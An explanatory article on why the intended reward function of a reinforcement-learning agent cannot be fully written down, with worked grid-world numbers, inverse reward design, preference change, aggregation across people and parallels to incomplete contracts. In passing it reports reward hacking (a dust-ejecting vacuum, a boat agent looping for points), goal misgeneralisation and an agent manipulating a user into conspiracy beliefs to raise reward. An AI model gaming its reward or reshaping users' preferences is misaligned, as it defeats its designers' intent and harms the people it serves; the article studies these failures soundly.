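# The true reward function problem: why it cannot be written down, the space of candidates, and the search for the intended one

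## Reward functions and the gap between what is written and what is meant

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, receives a number after each action and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the sum of these numbers. A designer sets the agent's task by choosing the reward function, the rule that produces the numbers. The true reward function is the one that would score behaviour as the designer intends in every environment the agent may meet. Designers rarely have that function written down, so they write a stand-in, called the proxy reward function, and the agent maximises that instead. The true reward function problem is how to recover the intended function from only proxies and other indirect evidence of what the designer meant.

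Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that researchers specify a goal and leave an optimisation algorithm to find the actions because it is too hard to code some behaviour line by line, such as reliably steering a mobile robot through a cluttered environment. He compares the algorithm to a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into machine instructions. Like a compiler, an optimiser also carries through any mistakes in what the programmer wrote.

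### A grid of six cells

A very small map is enough to explain the basic vocabulary. A robot starts at the lower left and can move one cell up, down, left or right. The run ends when it reaches the target.

| dirt | dirt | dirt |
|---|---|---|
| start (dirt) | grass | target |

The six cells are the states and the four moves are the actions. Together with the rules for how actions change states, they make up the environment. Here every move succeeds, but in general the rules may involve chance, so the same action in the same state can lead to different states. The environment does not include a reward function. Adding one, and usually a discount factor (explained below), gives a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in the field. Hadfield-Menell deliberately separates the environment from the reward function because the environment is a matter of physical fact, while the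 goal depends on what somebody wants.

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. If nothing is random, a policy produces a single trajectory from the start cell. If moves can fail, it can produce many, and the agent maximises the average reward across them.

The robot receives +1 for entering the target, +0.1 for entering a dirt cell and −0.2 for entering grass. These values come from an experiment in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which is also the source of the running example below. Here the reward depends on the state. In other works it depends on a state and an action together, or on a whole transition from one state to the next, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the last two forms as interchangeable.

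The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Going around over the dirt earns 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 1 = 1.3, while cutting across the grass earns −0.2 + 1 = 0.8. The detour has the higher return, as a designer who wants to protect the grass would hope. But a robot that maximises the plain sum can earn more than either route in a way the designer probably didn't intend. Given twenty moves, it can shuttle back and forth on dirt for nineteen and step onto the target with the last, for a return of 2.9.

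Discounting solves the problem in this case. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward by γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.8, the detour is worth 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.064 + 0.512 = 0.756, the grass route is worth −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, and shuttling on dirt forever is worth only 0.5, so the robot takes the detour and finishes promptly. The three rewards are the same as before, so the designer has to get γ right as well as the rewards. All the returns below use γ = 0.8.

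A feature is a measured property of a state or trajectory, such as terrain type. A linear reward function gives each feature a weight and adds up the products:

r(ξ; w) = w · φ(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + …

where ξ is the trajectory, φ(ξ) the list of its feature totals and w the list of weights. The detour has a discounted total of 2.44 for dirt (1 + 0.8 + 0.64), 0 for grass and 0.512 for the target. Multiplying by the weights 0.1, −0.2 and 1 gives 0.756 again. Once the features are fixed, then, writing a linear reward function means choosing a handful of weights, which sounds easy. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb, the choice of lane and more. They could both drive competently, they reported, and did not believe they could confidently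 write down the weights.

### Alice's robot meets lava

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors describe Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to travel to a target location. She expects it to cross mostly grass lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise those terrains. She uses its output to define a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. The robot behaves well in the places she planned for, but after deployment it encounters lava, which she never considered. Because the perception system's training data included no lava, it returns a meaningless classification. The reward function turns that into an arbitrary number, and the robot may drive straight into the lava.

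The six-cell grid is enough to reproduce the accident. If the middle cell of the top row becomes lava, and lava scores 0 because Alice gave it no weight, the upper route is worth 0.1 + 0 + 0.064 + 0.512 = 0.676. That is still more than the 0.6 for crossing the grass, so the robot drives over the lava to spare the lawn. Alice would readily have sacrificed the lawn to avoid the lava, but the reward function she wrote does not include that preference.

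A perfect lava detector would not have saved the robot, even though its perception system does fail in the story. In the simplest version of the experiment that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built on it, the robot has a reliable indicator for lava among its features. A robot that takes the proxy reward literally can still drive into the lava, because the designer considered only grass, dirt and the target when she chose the reward function.

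In his later thesis, Hadfield-Menell distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the first, an algorithm performs worse than its makers promised. He gives the example of fatal crashes of cars under Tesla's Autopilot, which better computer vision should make rarer. In the second, the system does very well at its stated objective, but the objective is wrong. His example is a recommendation system that maximises engagement and ends up promoting polarising or addictive material. More capable optimisation does not help in the second case, and he expects it to increase the harm, because people deploy capable systems where more is at stake and such systems are better at exploiting the gap between the stated goal and the intended one.

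The literature often calls such failures negative side effects or reward hacking. A negative side effect results from leaving something out of the objective, as Alice left out lava and King Midas left out his food and his family. Reward hacking occurs when an agent collects reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for the dust it picks up can eject the dust and collect it again.

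### The reward design problem

The formal version of Alice's task goes back to *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), who were thinking of evolution rather than an engineer. Their problem has an agent with a given way of learning, a space of reward functions it could be given, a probability distribution over environments, and a fitness function that assigns a number to the agent's whole history in an environment. The optimal reward function is the one in the space that leads to the highest expected fitness.

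Rewarding an agent only for events that raise its fitness does not always produce the most fitness. Singh and his co-authors tested this on a grid of 36 cells with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each time step the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn under them for 75,000 steps. Many of these functions produced more fitness than any that rewarded only fitness-raising events. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so thirst added a penalty of 0.04 when the agent was hungry. Larger penalties for thirst did worse, and some functions made relieving thirst so rewarding that the agents did not eat often enough.

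The agents had limited experience and a simple learning rule, and a little reward for drinking guided them towards the food. So even a designer who makes no mistakes may do best by giving the agent something other than the true objective. A proxy should be judged by the behaviour it produces, since differing from the true reward function is not in itself evidence of a mistake.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept this structure and moved the weakness from the agent to the designer, who can make mistakes. Their reward design problem has four parts:

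- a true reward function r*, which the designer has in mind and has not written down (for Alice, reach the target quickly, spare the grass, never touch lava);
- an environment without rewards, in which the designer expects the agent to operate (grass, dirt and a target);
- a set of proxy reward functions from which the designer may choose (here, all the weights she could put on the terrain types);
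- a model of the agent, which gives the probability of each trajectory under each proxy in that environment.

The designer aims to pick the proxy whose resulting behaviour earns the most true reward. Alice does this perfectly on the lava-free grid, where her proxy leads the robot to take the detour she wants. The fault arises because the robot ends up in a different environment from the one she designed the proxy for.

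*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) still uses this formulation. It states the problem with a fitness function that the designer can consult only by submitting a policy and receiving a score. In practice, a person who watches the agent often supplies that score. This is realistic for designers like Alice, who can judge a route long before she can write the rule behind her judgement.

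### Where the terms come from

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng assumed that an expert's behaviour reflects some "true" reward function, R*(s) = w*·φ(s), whose weights the learner cannot see. They put "true" in quotation marks, and a footnote suggests why. The true reward of driving, they wrote, is perhaps "our 'personal happiness'". This is easy to state in English, but an algorithm cannot use it until someone expresses it in terms of the states of the road. In 2017, *Inverse Reward Design* formalised the true reward function, r*, as an unobserved member of a space of possible reward functions.

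In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) named this space the true reward space. They point out that it can differ from the proxy reward space, the set from which the designer picks. The proxies may be simple enough for a person to handle, while the candidates for the true function are more complex. In most of their experiments, the true reward space contains a million functions, few enough for a computer to calculate an exact probability for each.

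*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) gives the plainest definitions. It defines the true reward function as the one that best represents the agent's intended behaviour, and the true reward space as a big set containing "all the possible reward functions". No computer could search every possible function, and in practice the set contains whichever ones the researcher chooses to include. All of these works also assume that a true function exists and can be found, which is open to doubt.

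### Choice, belief and loss in numbers

To learn anything from a proxy, one needs a view of how people come to choose it. The usual model is noisy-rational choice, in which better options are exponentially more likely. Applied to a designer, it reads

P(proxy | r*) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the expected true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the environment the designer had in mind, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose Alice, back on the grid without lava, chooses between a proxy that leads to the detour (true return 0.756) and one that leads across the grass (0.6). With β = 0 she picks at random; with β = 1 she picks the detour proxy 54 per cent of the time, and with β = 10, 83 per cent. As β grows without limit she never errs. The model makes costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones, a reasonable first guess about people, but it has no place for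 a designer who makes the same kind of mistake every time.

An onlooker can use Bayes' rule to update beliefs about the true reward function from such a choice. Each candidate's prior probability is multiplied by the probability that the candidate gives to what the designer actually did, and the results are rescaled to sum to one, giving the posterior probabilities. Suppose the onlooker has two candidates: Alice dislikes grass, at −0.2, or grass is as good to her as dirt, at +0.1. Under the second, the short route is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.756, so with β = 10 she would choose the detour proxy only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent if she dislikes grass. If she chooses the detour proxy and the onlooker's prior for "dislikes grass" was 50 per cent, the posterior is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.19), or 81 per cent. A more sceptical onlooker with a prior of 20 per cent would reach 52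 per cent, so the two would still disagree after seeing the same choice.

Regret measures the loss from an error as the true return of the best available policy minus the true return of the policy the agent follows. Suppose Alice's true reward function gives −10 for lava and, for simplicity, the robot survives the crossing. On the grid with lava, the robot's route has a true return of 0.1 − 8 + 0.064 + 0.512 = −7.324, while the best route, across the grass, has 0.6. The regret is about 7.9. The same proxy has zero regret on the original grid, which is why Mindermann and colleagues measure regret in test environments that were not used to choose the reward function.

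Alice could not have discovered the problem by testing on the original grid, however much she tested. Could she have written the right function with more care or time, or does something prevent it? If she could not, which functions should count as candidates for the one she meant, and who decides? Since several candidates may produce identical behaviour everywhere she looks, what would it mean to find the true one?

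## What makes a reward function the true one

Whether anyone can find the true reward function depends on what "true" means, and researchers use the word in at least four senses.

In the everyday sense, the true reward function is what the designer implicitly wants. Alice never thought about lava, but she would be dismayed to watch her robot drive into it, so it is natural to say she preferred the grass route all along. She has never put this preference into words, and it shows only in her reactions.

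"True" can also refer to the standard by which somebody judges results, such as the fitness function of Singh, Lewis and Barto. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, distinguishes an objective reward function, which evaluates the agent's behaviour, from the reward function that the designer builds into the agent to guide it. A standard can be completely explicit and still leave out things the designer cares about. If Alice scores her robot only on arrival time and the condition of the lawn, denting the garden gate does not lower its score.

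In a simulation, the true reward function is whatever the experimenter fixes at the start and hides from the algorithm. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, tested an algorithm that asks its user which states are off limits, but in the tests the program looked up the answers instead of asking a person. Experiments of this kind measure how well a method recovers a function that exists because the experimenter defined it, so they are not evidence that people have a true reward function.

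*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines the true reward function most precisely, as the one the designer would write down if she had enough time.

### Specification uncertainty

Marklund and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty a designer may have about how to describe an environment. She has empirical uncertainty when she doesn't know the relevant facts, and specification uncertainty when she knows them but hasn't yet turned them into a program. For example, someone can know the rules of chess without yet knowing which lines of Python implement them. A designer can have both kinds of uncertainty about an environment's rules and starting state. She has only specification uncertainty about the reward function, because Marklund and colleagues assume that a person could in principle specify her own preferences, given enough time.

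Other researchers usually treat the prior over reward functions as the agent's initial beliefs. Here it describes the designer's beliefs before she starts to deliberate. Suppose Alice, the designer, has not worked out how bad lava is. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she will end up with a program that scores it at −10, and a 30 per cent chance that she will end up with one that scores it at −1. The lava route is worth −7.324 under the first program and −0.124 under the second, so its expected value is −5.16. The grass route is worth 0.6 under both, so she can rule out the lava route before she finishes the program.

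This definition explains how a person can be uncertain about her own preferences. Its weakness is that it assumes deliberation always reaches the same conclusion. Alice might settle on −10 if she has just seen a burnt-out robot, and on −1 if she has spent the week repairing the lawn. In that case, "what she would write" could be more than one program, and her probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent are forecasts of a decision she has yet to make.

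### Functions that resemble the true reward

The best reward function to install can differ from the true one, as the experiment with hunger and thirst showed. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, links this difference to limits on the agent's ability to achieve its goals. The best function to install therefore depends on the agent's memory, planning and learning rule. The true reward function doesn't depend on these, so it should stay the same when Alice buys a faster computer.

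A reward model is a function that a program fits to human data, such as ratings or comparisons between two answers. It is an estimate, and the data reflect more than preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a model that infers from people's clicks that they like clickbait, and one that concludes that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose. The raters may not be reporting their own preferences either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people who compare a language model's answers typically judge how well each one follows the instructions or how harmless it is, and concludes that it is a mistake to describe this kind of training as recovering the "true reward function" in someone's head.

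Finally, a trained agent can end up pursuing something other than its reward function, even if that function is the true one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In a common design called actor-critic, the agent learns a value function, which predicts future reward, and judges plans by that prediction. *Reward Function Design* describes how training makes the value function approximate the reward function, and how the two differ in situations unlike those in training. If the target was on the right-hand side of every training map, Alice's robot might have learned to value moving right.

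### Two switches and a confused supervisor

Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that a true reward function may not exist if the designer misunderstands the environment. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the agent can no longer act once it reaches either state. The human supervisor wants the safe outcome but is mistaken about which switch leads to it.

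| | Left switch | Right switch |
|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor believes | safe | unsafe |
| What happens | unsafe | safe |

The paper describes what the supervisor wants as a set of expectations, each limiting how often the agent visits certain states. Here she expects it to visit the safe state at least sometimes and the unsafe state never. A reward function is "human-sufficient" if every policy she thinks the agent might adopt would meet her expectations in the world as she believes it to be. It is "misspecified" if at least one policy that is optimal in the real world violates an expectation.

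Rewards in this framework attach to a state and an action together. The agent cannot act in the end states, so only the rewards for pressing the left and right switches matter. If the left switch has the higher reward, the supervisor is satisfied with the function, but the agent ends up in the unsafe state. If the right switch has the higher reward, the agent does what she wants, but she would reject the function because she believes it leads to disaster. If the rewards are equal, both switches are optimal and one of them is unsafe, so the function is misspecified.

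No pair of numbers passes both tests. This example alone proves the theorem that, for some combinations of believed environment, real environment and expectations, every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. Mechergui and Sreedharan infer that one cannot speak of a single true reward function that holds in both environments.

The example stops working if the reward depends on the end state. Suppose the agent receives 1 for reaching the safe state and 0 for reaching the unsafe one. The supervisor approves this reward function, expecting the agent to press the left switch. The agent instead presses the right switch and reaches the safe state. A single function now passes both tests, even though the supervisor was wrong about which switch was safe.

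The theorem as worded is still true, but for the less interesting reason that it does not require the agent to be able to meet the expectations. If both switches led to the unsafe state, no reward function would help. The case that matters is one where the agent could meet the expectations in both the believed and the real environment. If the expectations are to reach a single goal state and avoid some forbidden states, one reward function always works in both environments. It gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty for each forbidden state that is large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain by entering it. Every optimal policy in either environment will then reach the goal and avoid the forbidden states. Mechergui and Sreedharan used expectations of this form in their experiments, with rewards attached to states. State rewards can fail for more complicated expectations,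 but this can happen even when the designer understands the environment perfectly, because state rewards cannot express some kinds of behaviour.

So a true reward function could still exist. The example shows only that a designer with false beliefs cannot express what she wants by rewarding the means to it. A reward for the left switch has the right effect only if the wiring is as she imagines, so it was never a good candidate for a function that holds in every environment.

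The practical warning still holds, because people do reward means to an end, and they leave out states they believe the agent cannot reach. Anyone who interprets such a reward function without knowing the designer's mistaken beliefs will misread it. The paper's algorithm therefore takes both the reward function and those beliefs as input. The designer cannot have meant to forbid a state that an optimal policy in the believed environment visits, or to require a state that such a policy skips. Ruling these out leaves a list of possibly forbidden states and a list of possibly required ones. The algorithm then searches for a policy in the real environment that avoids every state on the first list and visits every state on the second. If it cannot find one, it queries the designer about particular states.

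On grids of 9 to 144 cells, the new algorithm needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the task. A simplified version of inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method for inferring the true reward from a proxy, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. That comparison is weak evidence against inverse reward design, since the simplified version skipped calculating probabilities and could not ask questions. The new algorithm also had a complete description of the supervisor's false beliefs, which nobody would have in practice.

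Both the theorem and the algorithm assume that the supervisor and the agent divide the world into the same states, or at least that each of the agent's states corresponds to one of the supervisor's. Alice's problem is harder because she left lava out of her picture of the environment entirely, rather than being mistaken about where it was.

### Preferences with gaps

A designer who understands the environment may still have no complete ranking of outcomes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedoms. She may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. A reward function cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Giving both options a score of 5 doesn't solve the problem, because if wages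 abroad then rose slightly, emigrating might score 5.01 and rank higher, yet she may be just as torn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

They also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, such as honesty or beauty, then weighs those standards against each other as far as the context allows, and then decides. Suppose someone asks Alice how many seconds of delay a square metre of trampled lawn is worth. She may have had no answer until she heard the question, and she might have reached a different one if asked about the cost of reseeding. This is a serious difficulty for the idea of what she would write given enough time, because how she deliberates could affect what she concludes.

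Part of the best reply comes from the critics, who accept that people are willing to trade their values off against each other in fairly narrow contexts without sharp dilemmas, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. In those contexts, a single number per outcome is a reasonable summary. Alice's garden is one such context. Problems arise when designers extend the approach to a general assistant. They could give it a different reward function for each kind of request, but an assistant that maximises its total reward across all contexts would gain by steering the user towards requests that are easy to satisfy.

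A reward function can also represent gaps in the designer's preferences if it has several components instead of one, or assigns each outcome a range of values. Her preferences then correspond, in effect, to a set of ordinary reward functions, and the agent can leave a choice to her when those functions rank the options differently. This is similar to an onlooker's uncertainty between candidate reward functions, but evidence affects the two differently. An onlooker who does not know how much Alice dislikes trampled grass can find out by asking her. If she has no view on how to trade the lawn against the time, further questions will not uncover one, although they may prompt her to form it.

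### Preferences that the agent can change

Carroll and colleagues ask what an agent should maximise when its actions change the person it serves. In their main example, a system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores exposure at −100 and inaction at +10. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores exposure at +100 and inaction at −100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state.

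Suppose the system acts three times and Bob scores each step by how he feels about it when it happens. Constant exposure earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing earns 30. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction from moment to moment will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would have scored the same three exposures at −300 before the change and would score them at +300 after it.

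Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose in such cases. The results for Bob, when he starts in his natural state, are as follows.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | exposure | rewards changing him |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | exposure | ignores his earlier objections entirely |
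| Initial reward | Bob as he is at the start | inaction | can lock in whatever he wanted first |
| Natural shifts | Bob as he would have become without the system | inaction | gives up on helping him improve on that |
| Constrained real-time | Bob at each step, with any influence on his preferences ruled out | inaction | may allow little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | Bob now, looking one step ahead | inaction | can still favour clickbait |
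| Privileged reward | one version of Bob that somebody selects | depends on the selection | somebody has to select |
| Unambiguous improvement | every version of Bob, none of whom may lose compared with inaction | inaction | often allows only inaction |

Several of these protect Bob but give bad results in other cases. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. A system that maximises his initial reward function pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, where he loses 10 per step by his later evaluation.

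A third case is the most troubling for anyone who hopes to discover the right objective from data. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once it has done so, she is energised and wants the nudges. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same rewards as Bob, which makes the two cases mathematically identical. Yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and encourage Diana. Any justification for treating them differently has to come from outside the recorded rewards.

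An obvious response is to include the person's state of mind in the state of the environment, so that a single, fixed reward function can score the same action differently as Bob changes. Carroll and colleagues prove that once somebody has decided how to score whole trajectories, including the changes of mind within them, an ordinary reward function with the same optimal policies always exists. Its states record the full history, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score of the entire trajectory.

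A single true reward function can therefore exist even when preferences change. But the proof assumes that somebody has already decided which of Bob's evaluations should count, which is the hard part. The true reward function is therefore partly a choice about how to treat Bob, and perfect knowledge of his reactions would not settle that choice.

### More than one person

Even in games with a clear winner, people have to agree on the rules. The reward for a Go-playing program can be as simple as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. But Mathewson (2024) notes in *The Reward Problem* that different rule sets for Go give different results in rare cases, so AlphaGo's developers had to adopt one that gives a computable score for every game. Outside games, he observes, people often disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves from one day to the next.

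The usual way to get one function out of many people is to add theirs together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace the theoretical case for this to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person and the agent satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, and that the people share the same beliefs. Suppose also that the agent prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

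U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, on the grounds that a fair judge would imagine being equally likely to be any of the people involved.

The choice of weights can decide what the agent does. Suppose Alice shares her garden with a neighbour who thinks grass is as good to drive on as dirt. On the original grid, both value the detour at 0.756, but Alice values the short route at 0.6 and the neighbour values it at 0.9. With equal weights the short route scores 0.75, so the robot takes the detour. If Alice's weight falls below 0.48, it drives across the grass. The result also depends on the scale of each person's values, which is arbitrary. Doubling all the neighbour's values leaves his preferences unchanged, but with equal weights the short route then scores 1.2 and the detour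 1.134, so the robot drives across the grass. No observation of either person alone would reveal the correct scale.

Developers who train a reward model on comparisons from many raters make such a choice even if they don't notice it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a finding that this practice is equivalent to using the Borda count, a voting rule that scores options by their rank. They warn that if most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained on their pooled judgements is likely to cause harm.

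A simple reply for Alice's robot is that the designer's intentions define the true reward function, and she can take her neighbour's wishes into account as she sees fit. That is less satisfactory for a system that affects millions of people who never chose its designer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop trying to combine people's preferences and instead have the people affected negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays, such as the standards of a good assistant or a safe driver. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, different groups could each run their own system. This approach abandons a single reward function for humanity but still allows a true one for a particular job. If people agree on a standard specific enough to score behaviour, a designer can try to capture it much as she would try to capture her own wishes.

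### The true reward as a modelling device

Many researchers could accept most of these objections and still use r* as a compact rule for predicting which behaviour the designer would approve of. Alice does not need to have a number for grass in her mind, as long as a few weights predict her verdicts on maps she has not yet seen. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has a true reward function, but they similarly treat it as a useful abstraction for the sake of argument.

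One can test whether assuming a single fixed reward function r* works for a given person and task. Alice could judge the same set of routes twice, a month apart and in a different order. If one set of weights fits both rounds, it matters little whether those weights describe anything in her mind. If no set fits, the algorithm may not detect this. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the initial candidates, so an algorithm that assumes a fixed r* can assign high probability to one of them even when none is right. The agent would then act confidently on questions that Alice has not settled for herself.

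## Why designers cannot write the true reward function down

A more careful engineer than Alice might have remembered the lava. She would still have had little chance of getting the whole function right, and testing could not have told her that she had. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A reward function must give the right value to every situation the agent may reach.
2. The designer can check it in only a few of those situations.
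3. Many reward functions agree on those few and differ elsewhere.
4. A strong optimiser reaches the places where they differ.

### The four premises

A reward function is necessarily complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, describe it as a value for every combination of state and action. It cannot leave a property's value undecided, because a property with no weight counts for nothing. Specifying a reward function is easier when the agent can do little. A chess program acts only on the board, so its designer can write the whole reward in one line. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, contrast a single robot arm with an agent that can use the internet, and choosing music with cleaning a room, where there is more to damage.

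Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that designers usually check a reward function by thinking of some training scenarios and making sure that the reward leads to the right behaviour in those. Picking the scenarios that look hardest does not reliably improve this check. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), an algorithm chose the environments in which a simulated designer would next revise the reward, and this produced better results than choosing them at random or by difficulty. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, where the self-driving car crashed.

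The six-cell grid shows how little a successful test can establish. With the other numbers unchanged, the detour is worth 0.756 and the grass route is worth 0.8 plus the weight on grass, so the robot takes the detour for any grass weight below −0.044. Alice would see the same flawless run whether she wrote −0.2 or −0.5. The two weights produce different behavior if there is lava in the middle of the top row, even if Alice remembers it this time and scores it at −10. With grass at −0.2, the robot crosses the grass for a return of 0.6, as she would want. With grass at −0.5, crossing is worth only 0.3, less than the 0.5 from shuttling on dirt forever, so the robot never reaches the target.

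Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, define an environment's feasible set as the reward functions that produce the desired path in it. They had 80 people design rewards for grid worlds whose feasible sets differed in size. People took less time when the feasible set was large, since there were more right answers. But large sets also led to more regret in new environments, because finding a reward function that works where many do does little to rule out wrong ones.

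A weak agent might never discover the difference between the reward its designers wrote and the one they intended. Stronger agents often do, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of this from the work of more than 100 researchers. It traces both harmful exploits and brilliant discoveries to the same process, a search for whatever earns reward. That search produced AlphaGo's "Move 37", which broke the conventions of Go and helped to win the game. It also led an agent in a boat-racing game to spin in circles hitting targets for points and never finish the race. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes such exploits to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

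A collection of surprising cases cannot show how often such cases occur. Leike and colleagues point out that a more capable agent may also be better at avoiding unsafe states. The last premise is therefore a tendency, whose strength depends on how hard the agent searches and how much it can do in its environment.

Despite these difficulties, a suitable reward function exists whenever aligned behaviour is possible at all. Leike and colleagues show this much as Carroll and colleagues did with rewards that depend on the full history. Their function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is one the designer intends. This does not help Alice, because she would have to write down all such histories. The four premises show that she is unlikely to write the right function and that she could not recognise it by testing if she did. Working out how much she would have to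 write requires a separate calculation.

### Tacit knowledge, missing features and trade-offs

A designer may be unable to turn what she wants into a formula, even for a situation she has foreseen. Leike and colleagues suggest that some intentions have no simple, crisp formalisation. People can tell cats from dogs without being able to state the rule they use, and a designer may recognise considerate driving in the same way. More time to think would not necessarily help her state the rule.

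Sometimes a designer can state what she wants but has no way to measure it. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example of a self-driving car, she can reasonably reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will find it difficult to reward it for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows. In a linear reward function, she cannot assign a weight to a property that no feature represents, however well she understands it.

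The designer must also decide how much of one good thing is worth giving up for another. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list some of what a driving reward has to combine: progress, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Few people have decided how many minutes of delay they would accept to avoid a given risk of collision.

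A guess can look sensible and still be far off. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. Setting off has a positive expected return whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six, even though the crash penalty is five times the value of a successful drive. Moving the break-even point to one crash in 1,000 drives would require a crash return of −9,990, about 200 times the original penalty.

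### Contracts have the same gaps

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. A complete contract would state what the agent, here a person working for someone else, receives for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why such contracts are routinely impossible. They give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which looks complete. But neither party means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

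They match the reasons for gaps in contracts with reasons for errors in rewards:

| Why a contract has gaps | The parallel in reward design |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every contingency | Side effects that the designer did not foresee |
| Thinking and drafting cost money | Engineering and design cost money |
| A court cannot verify some facts, or the parties cannot describe them | No known learning method can implement some rewards |
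| The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | The designer expects to revise the reward |

They conclude from this that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". The comparison with contracts adds to the abstract argument, because people who write contracts have money at stake and still leave gaps. But it is inexact, because some gaps in contracts exist because one party is hiding information from the other, and a designer does not normally bargain with her robot.

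Contract theory also covers goals that nobody can measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. The economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that a weaker incentive for the measurable task, or none, can then be better. Here too, the best reward function to install differs from the true one. The designer of a self-driving car, for example, might do well to reward speed less than she could, so that her unreliable reward for cooperative driving still has some effect.

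People manage with incomplete contracts because the written terms are only part of the agreement. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. She walks around it, although the contract does not mention vases. She knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed, and she knows what a court or a neighbour would think. A robot with the same terms as its reward function knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need to draw on norms from outside the reward function, as the worker does. They think writing those norms into the machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, breaking the vase might be right if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment, but wrong again if the patients consider the vase sacred.

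### What happens when people try

Published reward functions for self-driving cars show how well experts write them in practice. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and examined ten of them in detail, usually with help from the papers' authors. They compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine scored the crash higher.

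They then calculated how far a car would have to travel per collision for driving to score as well as staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine functions, a car could reach that score while crashing about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, so real-world safety standards do not apply to it.

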